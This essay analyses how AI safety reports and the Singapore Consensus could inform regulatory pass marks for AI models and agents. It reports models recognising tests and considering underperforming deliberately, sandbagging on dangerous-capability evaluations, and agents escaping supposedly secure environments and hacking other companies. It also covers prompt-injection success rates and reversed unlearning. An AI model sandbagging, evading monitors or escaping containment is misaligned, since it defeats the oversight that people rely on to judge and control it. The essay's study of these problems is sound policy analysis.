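The 2026 chapters on risk management cast doubt on licensing models on the basis of tests. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's test results before release don't reliably predict how it performs in use. In one study they cite, researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warmer. The warmer models were 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories. They scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the more reliable models, so a regulator relying on those benchmarks would have had little basis for telling them apart.

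In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They can adapt their attacks to the model, but the results vary with who the testers are, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. In the second key update, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who try ten times still succeed about half the time with prompt injection, which means feeding a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success q, then

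1 − (1 − q)^10 = 0.5, and therefore q = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%.

If attempts were independent, the system would have about a 93% chance of withstanding one attack and about a 3% chance of withstanding 50. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some targets are easier than others, but a pass mark for resistance to attack would still mean very little unless the rule fixed the number of attempts in the test.

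Developers respond by layering safeguards. If each of three filters missed 10% of attacks, and their failures were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get through. But researchers have beaten layered systems with attacks designed to break each layer in turn, so a regulator shouldn't simply multiply the filters' miss rates.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a harder case. Some developers try to make such a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effect. A criterion for open-weight models would have to cover what a determined user could turn the model into. The developer also can't recall the model if the test proves inadequate.

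The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that its evidence is uneven. It marks with an asterisk any source published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors at such companies. The figures on prompt injection carry that mark because developers reported them about their own models. The evidence on the risk of losing control of AI comes largely from laboratory experiments and theory. The report also lists large gaps, including how to measure the severity and prevalence of new risks, how well safeguards work outside the laboratory, and whether companies are keeping their voluntary commitments.

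### Company thresholds and safety cases

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risk as their models become more capable. Most include "if-then commitments", under which the company will take a certain step if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. These commitments are close in form to regulatory criteria, with a property, a threshold and a consequence.

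Bengio and colleagues compare the frameworks in detail. These were the responses that five companies had attached to their highest levels of risk or capability by late 2025:

| Company | Highest level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical | Halt further development until safeguards meet a set standard |
| Meta | Critical | Stop development |
| Amazon | Critical capability threshold | No public release without appropriate safeguards |
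| Microsoft | High or critical | Further review and safeguards |
| NVIDIA | Model risk 5 | Detailed assessment, approved by an independent committee |

So a finding that would stop development at Meta might lead only to a committee meeting at NVIDIA. The levels are mostly defined in words. OpenAI defines "critical" as the ability to introduce "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm", and two careful people could easily disagree about whether a model has it. The AI companies xAI and Magic use numbers, but these are scores on capability benchmarks, which don't measure how much harm to expect. The frameworks generally lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear power use.

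Several developers now also refer to safety cases, usually to justify the safeguards they have chosen for a model that reaches a threshold. Bengio and colleagues describe adoption as limited and the method's suitability for general-purpose AI as contested. They cite an OECD study of 20 organisations that report on their risk management under a G7 scheme. Few of the organisations disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice, and without that check the main prediction of a safety case is untested.

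Enforcement is weaker still, with no standard external audit of whether a company follows its own framework. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, arguably the more important safeguard.

### How models recognise tests

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use (evaluation awareness) and find loopholes in the tests. This finding is particularly awkward for regulators.

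A model may be able to tell that it is being tested, because testers rarely use real situations. Giving a model control of a real power station to see whether it would sabotage it would be dangerous, so testers build an imitation, and imitations contain clues. For example, the task may be oddly convenient, or the instructions may not make sense. A model trained on a large part of the internet has also processed many descriptions of AI tests, so it may pick up on these clues, and its answer may depend on them.

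Researchers can sometimes see this happen in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. In one evaluation, testers asked OpenAI's o3 model questions about a dangerous capability and told it that a high score might lead to the capability's removal. In its chain of thought, o3 wrote that this might be a test of alignment and considered whether to "purposely degrade performance to avoid detection". In another evaluation, testers gave o3 unrealistic tasks to see if it would falsely mark them as complete. It wrote in its chain of thought that the tasks did not make sense and might be a test.

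In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous capabilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. This is a serious problem for if-then commitments, which impose restrictions when scores are high.

The evidence that models can recognise tests has strengthened quickly. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues could cite only a small number of studies, mostly in laboratories. By February 2026, they wrote that models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests". In the same month, Anthropic described a practical consequence in its technical report on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that early versions of the model often said in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial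 further experiments.

To see why this undermines a pass mark, suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will measure a failure rate of

0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%.

The model would stay under a 1% failure limit in testing even though it fails 5% of the time in real use. The rule of three doesn't correct for this. Without evaluation awareness, a model with a 5% failure rate would have about a one in five million chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. With evaluation awareness, the chance is 0.995^300, or about 22%. Running more trials would make the estimate more precise, but it would converge on the 0.5% failure rate in testing.

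A tester who knew how often the model recognised tests could correct for it. The chain of thought gives some indication, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there, and Bengio and colleagues report that penalising such behaviour in training can produce outputs that evade monitoring. More realistic tests reduce the problem but don't solve it. Anthropic has begun to examine models' internal computations for signs of evaluation awareness, but such methods are at an early stage. Developers can also release a model to a few users and measure failures in real use, though this works only for failures that society can tolerate.

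A regulator could still use behavioural tests if the rule included a check on the test itself. For example, it could require developers to report how often a model showed signs of recognising a test, and disregard the result if that rate exceeded a set limit. Apollo in effect applied such a check, using its own judgment about the limit.

### What a regulator could take from the report

The report helps most with the property, one of the four parts of a criterion. Bengio and colleagues list capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control and define them by a system's observable outputs and effects. For instance, "oversight evasion" covers behaviours that circumvent or disable monitoring. A legislator could use that definition almost unchanged, without having to decide whether a machine can have intentions.

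The report lists benchmarks, red-teaming, audits, field tests and a dozen other test methods, but doesn't specify how many trials to run, how many attempts an attacker gets or how to score the answers. Its warnings are more useful than this list, because an official drafting a test protocol could turn them into requirements, such as testing in several languages and disclosing the tools available to the model.

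The International AI Safety Report gives no pass mark that AI assurance could adopt. On loss of control, it says it is difficult to determine when a model would be dangerous enough "to warrant mandatory mitigation". It adds that capabilities may interact in ways researchers don't understand, so even with an agreed threshold it would be hard to tell whether a model had crossed it. Casper and Mindermann, who also worked on the report, treat practical thresholds as a subject for future research.

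Some governments already use a simpler threshold, the amount of computing power used to train a model. Its advantage is that officials can measure it before a model exists. But developers can now improve results by letting a model use more computing power when it answers, so a model can become more capable without getting closer to the threshold.

The report doesn't propose consequences either, though it describes those that companies and a few laws have chosen. A regulator who wanted a complete criterion could take a definition and a set of precautions from the report but would have to find the rest elsewhere.

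### How quickly the findings age

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) covers evidence published before December 2025. At that point, AI agents could "reliably complete" some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By late 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

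This apparent sixteenfold increase in a year, assuming an eight-hour working day, is slightly overstated because "often" is a looser standard than "reliably". In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues had already reported tasks of over two hours on a measure that requires success only half the time. The 2026 report also cited research in which the length of tasks that agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Two doublings from two hours give eight hours by December 2026, so a reader who had extrapolated that trend would not have been very surprised, though one who had remembered only "half an hour" would have been badly misled.

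Findings about danger have held up less well. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report said that fully autonomous cyberattacks "remain limited" because AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long attacks without human help, according to the trade publication TechInformed. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, described how agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few successful attacks don't prove that agents can do this reliably, so the February finding may have been accurate when the report came out, but it would have been a poor guide to the risk five months later.

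These agents were also running inside the companies that built them, so a pass mark that applied only at public release would have come too late. The 2026 report did warn that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public, but only in one sentence of a discussion of why outside researchers struggle to check companies' work.

The series uses key updates to keep its findings current, which works well for a survey. The October update appeared nine months after the first full report and corrected its account of what AI agents could do. Quick updates help less when the report is used as a source of legal criteria, because legislators would still have to choose between citing a fixed edition and making an open-ended reference. The parts of the report that are safest to build into law are those that change slowly, such as definitions and the requirements for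 a sound test. Statements about what models can do today are the least suitable, although they are what most readers want from the report.

### Government uses and criticism

So far, governments have used the report mainly as background reading. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the report's findings were to inform discussions at India's February 2026 AI summit. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, singled out model evaluations, capability thresholds and if-then commitments as practical approaches, which comes closer to endorsing them than the chapters do. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has a web page about the report that names the Australian panel member. None of this gives the report legal force.

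The most developed criticism of the report is that it concentrates on technical ways of reducing risk. Roel Dobbe makes this objection in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full edition. Dobbe writes from the tradition of system safety, in which engineers treat safety as a property of a whole arrangement of machines, people and institutions. On this view, technical assessments often miss hazards because many hazards depend on where and how people use a system.

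The 2026 edition partly addresses the objection. It discusses system safety analysis and testing in real settings, devotes a section to how societies can absorb harm from AI, and lists Dobbe among its informal reviewers. However, it also narrows the report's scope to frontier risks, which runs counter to the objection.

Dobbe's argument implies that a regulator should set criteria for deployed systems instead of models. That works for a medical product, which has a known purpose and a known kind of user. It is much harder to do for a general-purpose model before release, when the regulator has only a forecast of its uses.

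## The Singapore Consensus on research priorities, 2025 and 2026

The International AI Safety Report describes what researchers know about AI risks and where evidence is lacking. The Singapore Consensus lists research that might fill those gaps. Such a list wouldn't normally set a pass mark, but people from rival companies and countries used it to make some unusually blunt statements about what safety tests can't show.

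### The meetings of April 2025 and May 2026

Singapore's government convened the first meeting two months after an AI summit in Paris, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint declaration. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped write the Consensus, said that Paris "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*).

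*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) resulted from a meeting on 26 April 2025 and appeared twelve days later. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including American and Chinese researchers, government officials, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, again drew more than 100 people, this time from 13 countries. *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, the event page of IMDA, the Singapore agency that helped to run the meeting, gives three reasons for an update: more capable models, the expected spread of AI agents and growing misuse. The 2026 contributors included staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, none of which had appeared on the 2025 list. Casper and Mindermann were among the lead writers of the new edition, which came out that summer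 with a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

### What "consensus" meant

In 2025 a planning committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prepared a consultation draft. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from companies, academics and government institutes. They sent the draft to every participant and revised it over several rounds, using comments made in writing and at the meeting. The 2026 edition went through much the same process. By then the committee had grown to 14 and included an official from IMDA and a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

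Neither Song and colleagues nor Casper and Mindermann describe a vote, a record of dissent or a formal sign-off. "Consensus" here seems to mean that the writers kept what most participants supported and changed or dropped what too many disputed. An outsider can't tell how many people objected to a given sentence, whereas readers of an IPCC report could look for an answer in the published review comments.

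The organisers also had some reason to leave out whatever people couldn't agree on. According to the conference's web page, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the document "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" on which areas of research matter.

Casper and Mindermann report a high level of agreement on priorities but acknowledge that contributors disagree about how to prioritise the research objectives. This is an odd limitation for a list of priorities, since the participants apparently agreed on what belonged on it but not on what should come first.

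Agreeing on a research topic is also much easier than agreeing on a rule. Adding a topic has almost no downside for the participants and may bring some of them grants, whereas a pass mark would block somebody's product. The agreement in Singapore is therefore only weak evidence that the same people could have agreed on criteria. It also does not commit their employers, since the 2025 contributors took part in their individual capacities.

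### From three areas of research to four

Song and colleagues divided the research into risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers specifying how a system should behave, building it and verifying that it meets the specification. Control means monitoring a running system and intervening when it goes wrong.

To address the danger that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, researchers in risk assessment would measure how much the model helps a novice. Researchers in development would look for ways to remove weapons-related material from its training data, and those in control might build a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The boundary between development and control depends partly on what counts as the system. A regulator would have to decide this before testing anything, because a model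 without its filter could fail a test that the finished product passes.

In 2025, societal resilience took up only one paragraph at the end of the material on control. Casper and Mindermann made it a fourth area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention wasn't enough. It covers monitoring AI across society, preparing for incidents and recovering from them, and building institutions for a world with many AI agents. In the biological example, it would include screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker even after the model had helped them.

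This change matters for anyone designing a release criterion. Casper and Mindermann cite estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a regulator blocked a closed model because of a dangerous capability, a developer, possibly in another country, might release an open model with the same capability within a year. The block would still delay the capability's release, but the value of the delay would depend heavily on what hospitals, DNA suppliers and software companies did in those months.

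### Why rivals might share a risk threshold

Both editions identify "areas of mutual interest", meaning safety work that competitors could reasonably share. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash damages confidence in flying generally. In AI, the examples include reports of serious incidents and filters that remove child abuse material from training data, where no developer wants it. Song and colleagues defined these areas as work that developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely". The 2026 edition defines them as work with "minimal downside risks", which is a less demanding standard.

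Both editions give risk thresholds as their first example. A threshold reveals little about how to build an AI model, and a company may be more willing to respect one if its rivals do too. A small mathematical model with invented numbers shows when this mutual restraint would work.

Suppose two companies each have a model that exceeds a threshold. Each can hold its model back to add safeguards or release it now. Holding back costs a company d if its rival also holds back, and a larger amount D if the rival releases and takes its customers. Every release above the threshold costs each company an average of h, through accidents and public backlash.

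If the rival holds back, a company loses d by holding back and h by releasing. If the rival releases, the company loses D + h by holding back and 2h by releasing. So the company will hold back alongside its rival if d < h, but will hold back alone only if D < h.

Let d be $10 million, D $30 million and h $20 million. Each company would hold back if it expected the other to hold back, since $10 million is less than $20 million. If it expected the other to release, it would release too, losing $40 million instead of $50 million. Both would be better off if both held back, but neither wants to do it alone. A shared threshold could help them, provided each could check what the other was doing.

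If h were only $5 million, each company would release no matter what the other did, and a shared threshold would achieve nothing unless a law enforced it. Casper and Mindermann give some reason to fear that this is often the case. They write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives alone were not enough to prevent them.

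Sharing tests is riskier than sharing thresholds. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that work on evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities could leak national security information to a rival. Song and colleagues also caution that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive. But a threshold means little without its test, because two governments could both adopt a limit of "5 percentage points of uplift" and mean quite different things by it if one used a much easier task.

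One possible solution is a secure testing facility that prevents evaluators from copying the model and developers from seeing the exact tests. Both editions list this as a goal. Casper and Mindermann consider it technically possible, though somebody still has to build it and decide how much access each kind of test requires.

### Why a clean test doesn't rule out a capability

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus state that existing tests can't yet "rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". The sentence is unchanged in the 2026 edition, although AI developed quickly in the fifteen months between the two.

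A model's capabilities are broad and depend on context, so testers who fail to draw one out may have used the wrong method. Song and colleagues give the example of a system that provided bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release, and the developer could have run thousands of tests in plain English without finding it. Tools, memory and the software around a model can also change what it can do.

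The value of a clean result depends on how good the tests are at finding what they are looking for. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the model has a certain dangerous capability, and let s be the chance that the tests would reveal it if it were there. Assume that the tests never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the model has the capability is

p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

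If p is 30% and s is 95%, a clean result lowers the probability to about 2%. If s is only 50%, the probability is still about 18%. Whether a clean result could justify release therefore depends on s, which testers seldom know. A model that recognises the test and hides the capability would lower s further.

A laboratory can measure s for a virus test by running it on samples that are known to contain the virus. Similarly, AI researchers can deliberately build models with hidden flaws and check whether a test finds them. Song and colleagues compare these models to mice in which medical researchers induce a disease. Building such models is a promising way to estimate s, but a test that finds a planted flaw may still miss one that arose by accident.

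### Why the worst observed behaviour is only a lower bound

Casper and Mindermann added a second limit in 2026. The worst behaviour that testers find can serve only as a lower bound on the worst harm that a model could cause. If H(x) is the harm that results from using a model in situation x, testers can try only a small set of situations, S, out of all possible situations, X. Whatever they choose,

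the largest H(x) in S ≤ the largest H(x) in X.

Further testing can raise the left-hand side but never lower it, and the results don't show how far apart the two sides are. The rule of three doesn't help here because it assumes that tasks are drawn at random from normal use, whereas an attacker may need only one input that works.

In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect that its GPT-4o model was excessively sycophantic. The model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Testers had observed milder behaviour than the model showed in use.

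Testers can narrow the gap by making their tests harsher. They can undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests, give it tools, or slightly alter its internal weights. Each method may reveal worse behaviour, and a regulator should probably require some of them. But the tests still show only the worst behaviour that testers happened to find. Casper and Mindermann conclude that established evaluation methods can't provide high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks.

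### Why quantitative verification can't fill the gap

Instead of testing every situation, engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove mathematically that a system has a certain property in all of them. Song and colleagues describe this as giving a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". Other quantitative methods aim to put an upper limit on the probability of failure, as engineers do for jet engines and nuclear reactors.

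Both editions nevertheless conclude that, with current models and methods, these techniques can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave. One obstacle is specifying the required behavior precisely enough to check. A computer can check that a program never writes outside its allotted memory, but not that a model never helps anyone make a weapon. The same biology protocol may help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker, and an attacker can split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless.

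Another obstacle is that proving a model's actions will be safe requires a mathematical account of what those actions will cause in the outside world. Song and colleagues discuss building such accounts from causal models or simplified physical laws, but acknowledge that they are hard to construct. A valid proof based on a poor account could still fail to describe what happens.

Verification is more useful for the parts around a model. For example, a developer might prove that the software confining an agent never opens a network connection. The proof would be valuable evidence about one escape route, but it would not show whether the agent could persuade an employee to open the connection for it.

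### Risk thresholds and red lines in the two editions

If the Singapore process were moving towards criteria, the change should be easiest to see in its treatment of thresholds.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What thresholds do | "useful markers for further intervention" | "early warnings or red lines" |
| Research still to do | Technical "red lines" or risk thresholds | Practical thresholds for unacceptable risk in a certain use |
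| Red lines for loss of control | Not mentioned | "clear, operationalizable red lines" are a priority |
| Numerical limits | None | None |

The language became firmer in 2026, since a red line implies that somebody has to stop, while a marker for further intervention might lead only to more discussion. The 2026 wording also ties a threshold to a particular use, as a regulator would need to do. But all of this is still future work. For the red lines on loss of control, Casper and Mindermann refer the reader to their section on assessing that risk, which doesn't draw any.

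The Singapore Consensus does offer some material for a red line. It describes experiments on whether models can copy themselves to other machines or resist being shut down, and notes that the results apply to a particular model, environment, task and budget. A red line could use the same terms. For instance, it might require a developer to stop if a model with $1,000 and ordinary internet access copied itself to a new machine in more than 1 of 100 attempts (the figures are invented). A tester could apply that rule, but the research agenda can't supply a reason to set the threshold at 1 attempt instead of 10.

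Both editions give almost the same example of a risk threshold, in which a system that could "substantially assist" malicious users in carrying out cyberattacks "may be considered an unacceptable risk". In 2026, Casper and Mindermann also report that attackers had used one of Anthropic's models in a largely automated series of cyberattacks, and that some developers' evaluations no longer ruled out a "high" level of cyber risk. Arguably the industry had already crossed the example threshold. Crossing it has no consequence in the document, because nobody had defined "substantially", decided who judges whether the risk is unacceptable, or specified what should happen if it is.

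Some of the work on thresholds is purely a matter of measurement. Take the invented rule for biological risk, with its limit of 5 percentage points and its minimum of 200 novices. Suppose that the researchers split the 200 equally into two groups, and that about a fifth of each group completes the task. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups is then

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) ≈ 11 percentage points.

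A study of the minimum size would be too imprecise to enforce the rule. To be confident that the true uplift was below 5 points, a regulator would have to require a measured uplift of −6 points, meaning that people did worse with the model than without it. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 6,000 novices.

Song and colleagues had a separate section on problems like this, which they called metrology, the science of measurement. They argued that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins and help to identify thresholds more precisely. The 2026 edition uses stronger language about thresholds but gives less prominence to the measurement that would make them enforceable. It no longer has a metrology section, although it still covers the quality of benchmarks and audits.

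There is good reason for someone other than the developers to settle these questions. Casper and Mindermann observe that some AI companies recently revised their safety frameworks when their models crossed earlier thresholds or when regulations took effect. A company may have sound reasons to change a badly chosen threshold, but outsiders will find those reasons hard to trust if the company's own model has just crossed that threshold.

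### Using the agreed limits to refuse a claim

A sceptic could argue that a research agenda is the opposite of a standard, because it lists the methods people lack, whereas a standard specifies what to do with existing ones. The Singapore Consensus excludes policy research, and its most direct use is in allocating money. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, welcomed offers to fund the research that the participants had prioritised. A company that wanted to delay regulation could quote the Consensus as proof that the science wasn't ready.

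*Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by representatives of Singapore's IMDA for the OECD's AI policy site, presented the 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus as a research roadmap that would help ensure that local systems follow "international best practices". That claim goes too far, since a list of research topics contains few practices to follow.

But agreement about what tests can't show is useful, because a regulator can use it to decide which claims to reject. Suppose a developer applies for permission to release a model and states that it "passed all dangerous capability tests". If the developer means that the model has no dangerous capabilities, the regulator should reject the claim, because no current set of tests can rule them out. The developer may instead mean that because the worst answer in testing was mild, the worst answer in use will be mild too. That doesn't follow,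 because testing gives only a lower bound on how bad the answers can be. If the developer adds that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million, the regulator should ask where the number came from, since researchers have no established method of verifying such a figure for a frontier system.

After these refusals, the developer can still claim that certain testers, working under certain conditions, didn't get the model to do certain things. For such a claim to be meaningful, Casper and Mindermann write, an evaluation report should document the system version, the environment, the task, the method used to draw out the capability, the definition of success, and the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk.

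Suppose the regulator asks for these details and learns that the developer tested an earlier version of the model, without internet access and with its refusals switched on. Two testers spent three days on the work. They recorded a dangerous result only if the model completed an entire cyberattack without help, so a model that completed nine steps out of ten would have passed. The original statement was true, but it gave the regulator almost no reason to approve the release.

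A government could turn this into a rule today. It would send back any application that treated a test's failure to find a capability as proof that the capability was absent, or that left out any of the required details. The rule would have all the parts of a criterion, but it would apply to the developer's evidence, not to the model's safety.

No developer can currently rule out every dangerous capability, so a regulator that demanded proof of their absence would block careful and careless companies alike. If the regulator accepted honest statements of uncertainty instead, it would still have to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, and the Singapore Consensus contains no guidance on that. A developer could also argue that it is unfair to demand proof nobody can provide.

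The agreed limits are most useful for stopping a regulator from approving a model for a bad reason. They will also need regular review, because the Singapore Consensus describes what "current" tests and methods can't do, and a law that treated those limits as permanent might one day exclude good evidence.

Singapore's government has looked elsewhere for standards. Teo announced a scheme to accredit independent AI testers, and said that governments need their own technical expertise to judge whether the risks they are taking are acceptable. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further at the United Nations in September 2026. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it too late to ask for a pause in AI development and called instead for institutions that could set safeguards and standards. He also wanted common rules and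 testing standards, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

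## The ten principles for AI agents added to the Singapore Consensus in 2026

In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann published a 30-page companion report alongside the new research agenda. It is the closest the Singapore process has come to standards. The report covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It describes what organisations already do, or are told to do, to manage the risks of agents, while the research agenda lists what researchers should study next.

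A person may notice a chatbot's mistake before acting on the answer, but an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file by the time anyone notices its mistake. Agents are also spreading quickly. In early 2026, OpenClaw, a free agent that people can run on their own computers, became one of the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Casper and Mindermann cite early research in which agents carried out unauthorised actions for people who weren't their owners.

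### How the writers looked for convergence

The Singapore Consensus starts with hazards that other bodies had already identified. Its sources include a Chinese standards committee, several national cybersecurity agencies and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities. It matches each hazard to a principle for reducing it. For each principle, it collects laws and official guidance that call for it, and company documents and research papers that describe how to apply it.

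When several sources had independently recommended or implemented the same principle, the Singapore Consensus treated this as a sign of convergence. For example, OpenAI runs its coding agent Codex in an isolated environment with network access off by default, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has built a platform that runs agents in isolated environments. The text of the principles went through the same kind of review as the research agenda.

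Companies' practices are a different sort of evidence from the agreement on research priorities, because building a control into a product costs money and may annoy customers. These practices should therefore be more informative to a regulator than what companies' staff endorse at a conference, although much of the evidence here comes from companies' own descriptions.

### The ten principles and their hazards

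| Principle | Hazard it addresses |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent has or gains more access than its task requires |
| Traceable identity | Nobody can tell which agent acted, or on whose authority |
| Auditability | Missing records prevent an investigation |
| Validated deployment | An organisation releases an agent without knowing how it fails |
| Adversarial resilience | Attackers hijack the agent or the tools it depends on |
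| Multi-agent stability | Errors spread and grow as agents interact |
| Runtime assurance | An agent's behaviour drifts after approval |
| Interruptibility | Nobody can stop the agent or reverse its actions |
| Legibility | People can't understand why the agent acted |
| Human oversight | An agent takes a serious or irreversible step without human review |

Casper and Mindermann also divide the work of applying each principle among parties such as the agent's developer, the organisation that deploys it and the cloud company that hosts it. This helps a regulator decide whom a rule should bind.

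### Least privilege

Under least privilege, an agent should have only the access its current task requires, and that access should change with the task. An agent that pays invoices, for instance, needs to read invoices and pay known suppliers, but it doesn't need to read staff email.

Developers should tie permissions to the task, prohibit some actions altogether and check each tool call before it runs. Deployers should adapt the limits to their own setting and require new authorisation for anything outside them. Cloud platforms should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks. Anthropic argues that an agent needs both file and network restrictions, because a compromised agent could use unrestricted file access to escape its network limits, or unrestricted network access to escape its file limits.

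Official guidance in several countries repeats the principle of least privilege. Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* describes a framework that advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and data to the minimum necessary at the design stage. Singapore's cybersecurity agency gives similar advice in a draft. China's industry ministry tells deployers to enforce least privilege and not to give agents administrator rights. In the United States, the standards agency NIST has suggested different levels of trust for different settings. But Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that least privilege is "not yet an enforceable regulation".

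The principles don't include a procedure for checking the limits on an agent's access, but the controls they describe suggest one. An inspector could first compare the agent's permissions with its logs. If an invoice agent holds 12 permissions and used only five in the past month, its owner should have to justify the other seven. The inspector could then use the agent's account to attempt forbidden actions, such as opening staff email or paying an unknown supplier, all of which should fail.

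The inspector can send these requests without involving the model, which avoids evaluation awareness. The firewall could still have a flaw that a capable agent would find. In the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, agents reached the internet from environments that were supposed to be secure, so the inspector would need skilled attackers as well as a checklist.

Establishing that the remaining permissions are the minimum is harder. The inspector could remove them one at a time and see whether the agent still completes its task, but the result may depend on the order. Suppose the agent can find a supplier's address in either a database or an email archive. If the inspector removes access to the database first, the agent will need the archive, which is probably more sensitive, so somebody has to decide which kind of access is worse.

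The deployer also defines the task. Most permissions are clearly excessive if the task is "pay approved invoices", but the deployer can defend almost all of them if it is "help the finance team with whatever they need". A regulator would have to limit how broadly a deployer may describe a task, or the principle would restrict very little.

### How permissions can limit the worst case

Least privilege has an advantage that behavioural tests lack. The worst behaviour that testers observe gives only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, but permissions can sometimes provide an upper bound. Suppose the invoice agent may make at most 20 payments a day, of at most $500 each, and that the company's accountants would notice and stop any fraud within three days. Then

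maximum loss = payments per day × largest payment × days until someone stops it = 20 × $500 × 3 = $30,000.

This limit holds whatever the model does, as long as the software enforces the caps and the accountants do their job. A regulator could base a pass mark on this limit without knowing anything about the model's goals.

The method works only for harms that someone can count and limit. An agent that can access a customer database and send email could leak the whole database in one message, so a limit of 20 emails a day would offer little protection.

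Inspecting agents' permissions also becomes less reliable when agents from different organisations interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the first setting, an inspector can examine every permission. In the other two, an agent that isn't allowed to do something might ask another organisation's agent to do it, and the inspector may have no right to see what the second agent can access.

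### Validated deployment

Validated deployment sounds more like a release criterion. Under this principle, organisations should evaluate an agent and decide whether to release it by standards that reflect its autonomy, the sensitivity of its setting and the range of things it can do. They should also have criteria for updating and withdrawing it.

However, Casper and Mindermann specify no failure rate, number of trials or required test. Their table of hazards lists "risk-gated deployment thresholds" as an example of good practice, but they don't propose any thresholds. Developers are to build the evaluations, deployers are to set the criteria, and outside evaluators are to verify that agents meet them. The organisation hoping to benefit from an agent would therefore choose the standard the agent has to meet.

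The official documents behind the principle mostly do the same. A Chinese framework classifies AI systems for safety by how critical their use is, how intelligent they are and how widely people use them. NIST's framework calls for minimum performance and an explicit decision on whether to deploy. Both were written for AI in general. The *Agentic Risk Capability Framework*, from GovTech Singapore, the agency that builds the government's digital services, is designed for agents and assesses risk by what an agent can do.

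There is more detail on methods of testing. Anthropic recommends grading an agent's work with fixed rules where possible, another language model where necessary, and people where the results need further validation. It has also released Petri, a tool in which one AI agent builds realistic situations to test another. Language models score the transcripts, and people review the most worrying ones. The UK AI Security Institute has used Petri in its testing. Singapore's AI safety institute and its South Korean counterpart jointly tested whether agents could complete routine work without leaking data. A regulator could build on any of these methods, but would still have to set a passing standard, such as how many data leaks to allow.

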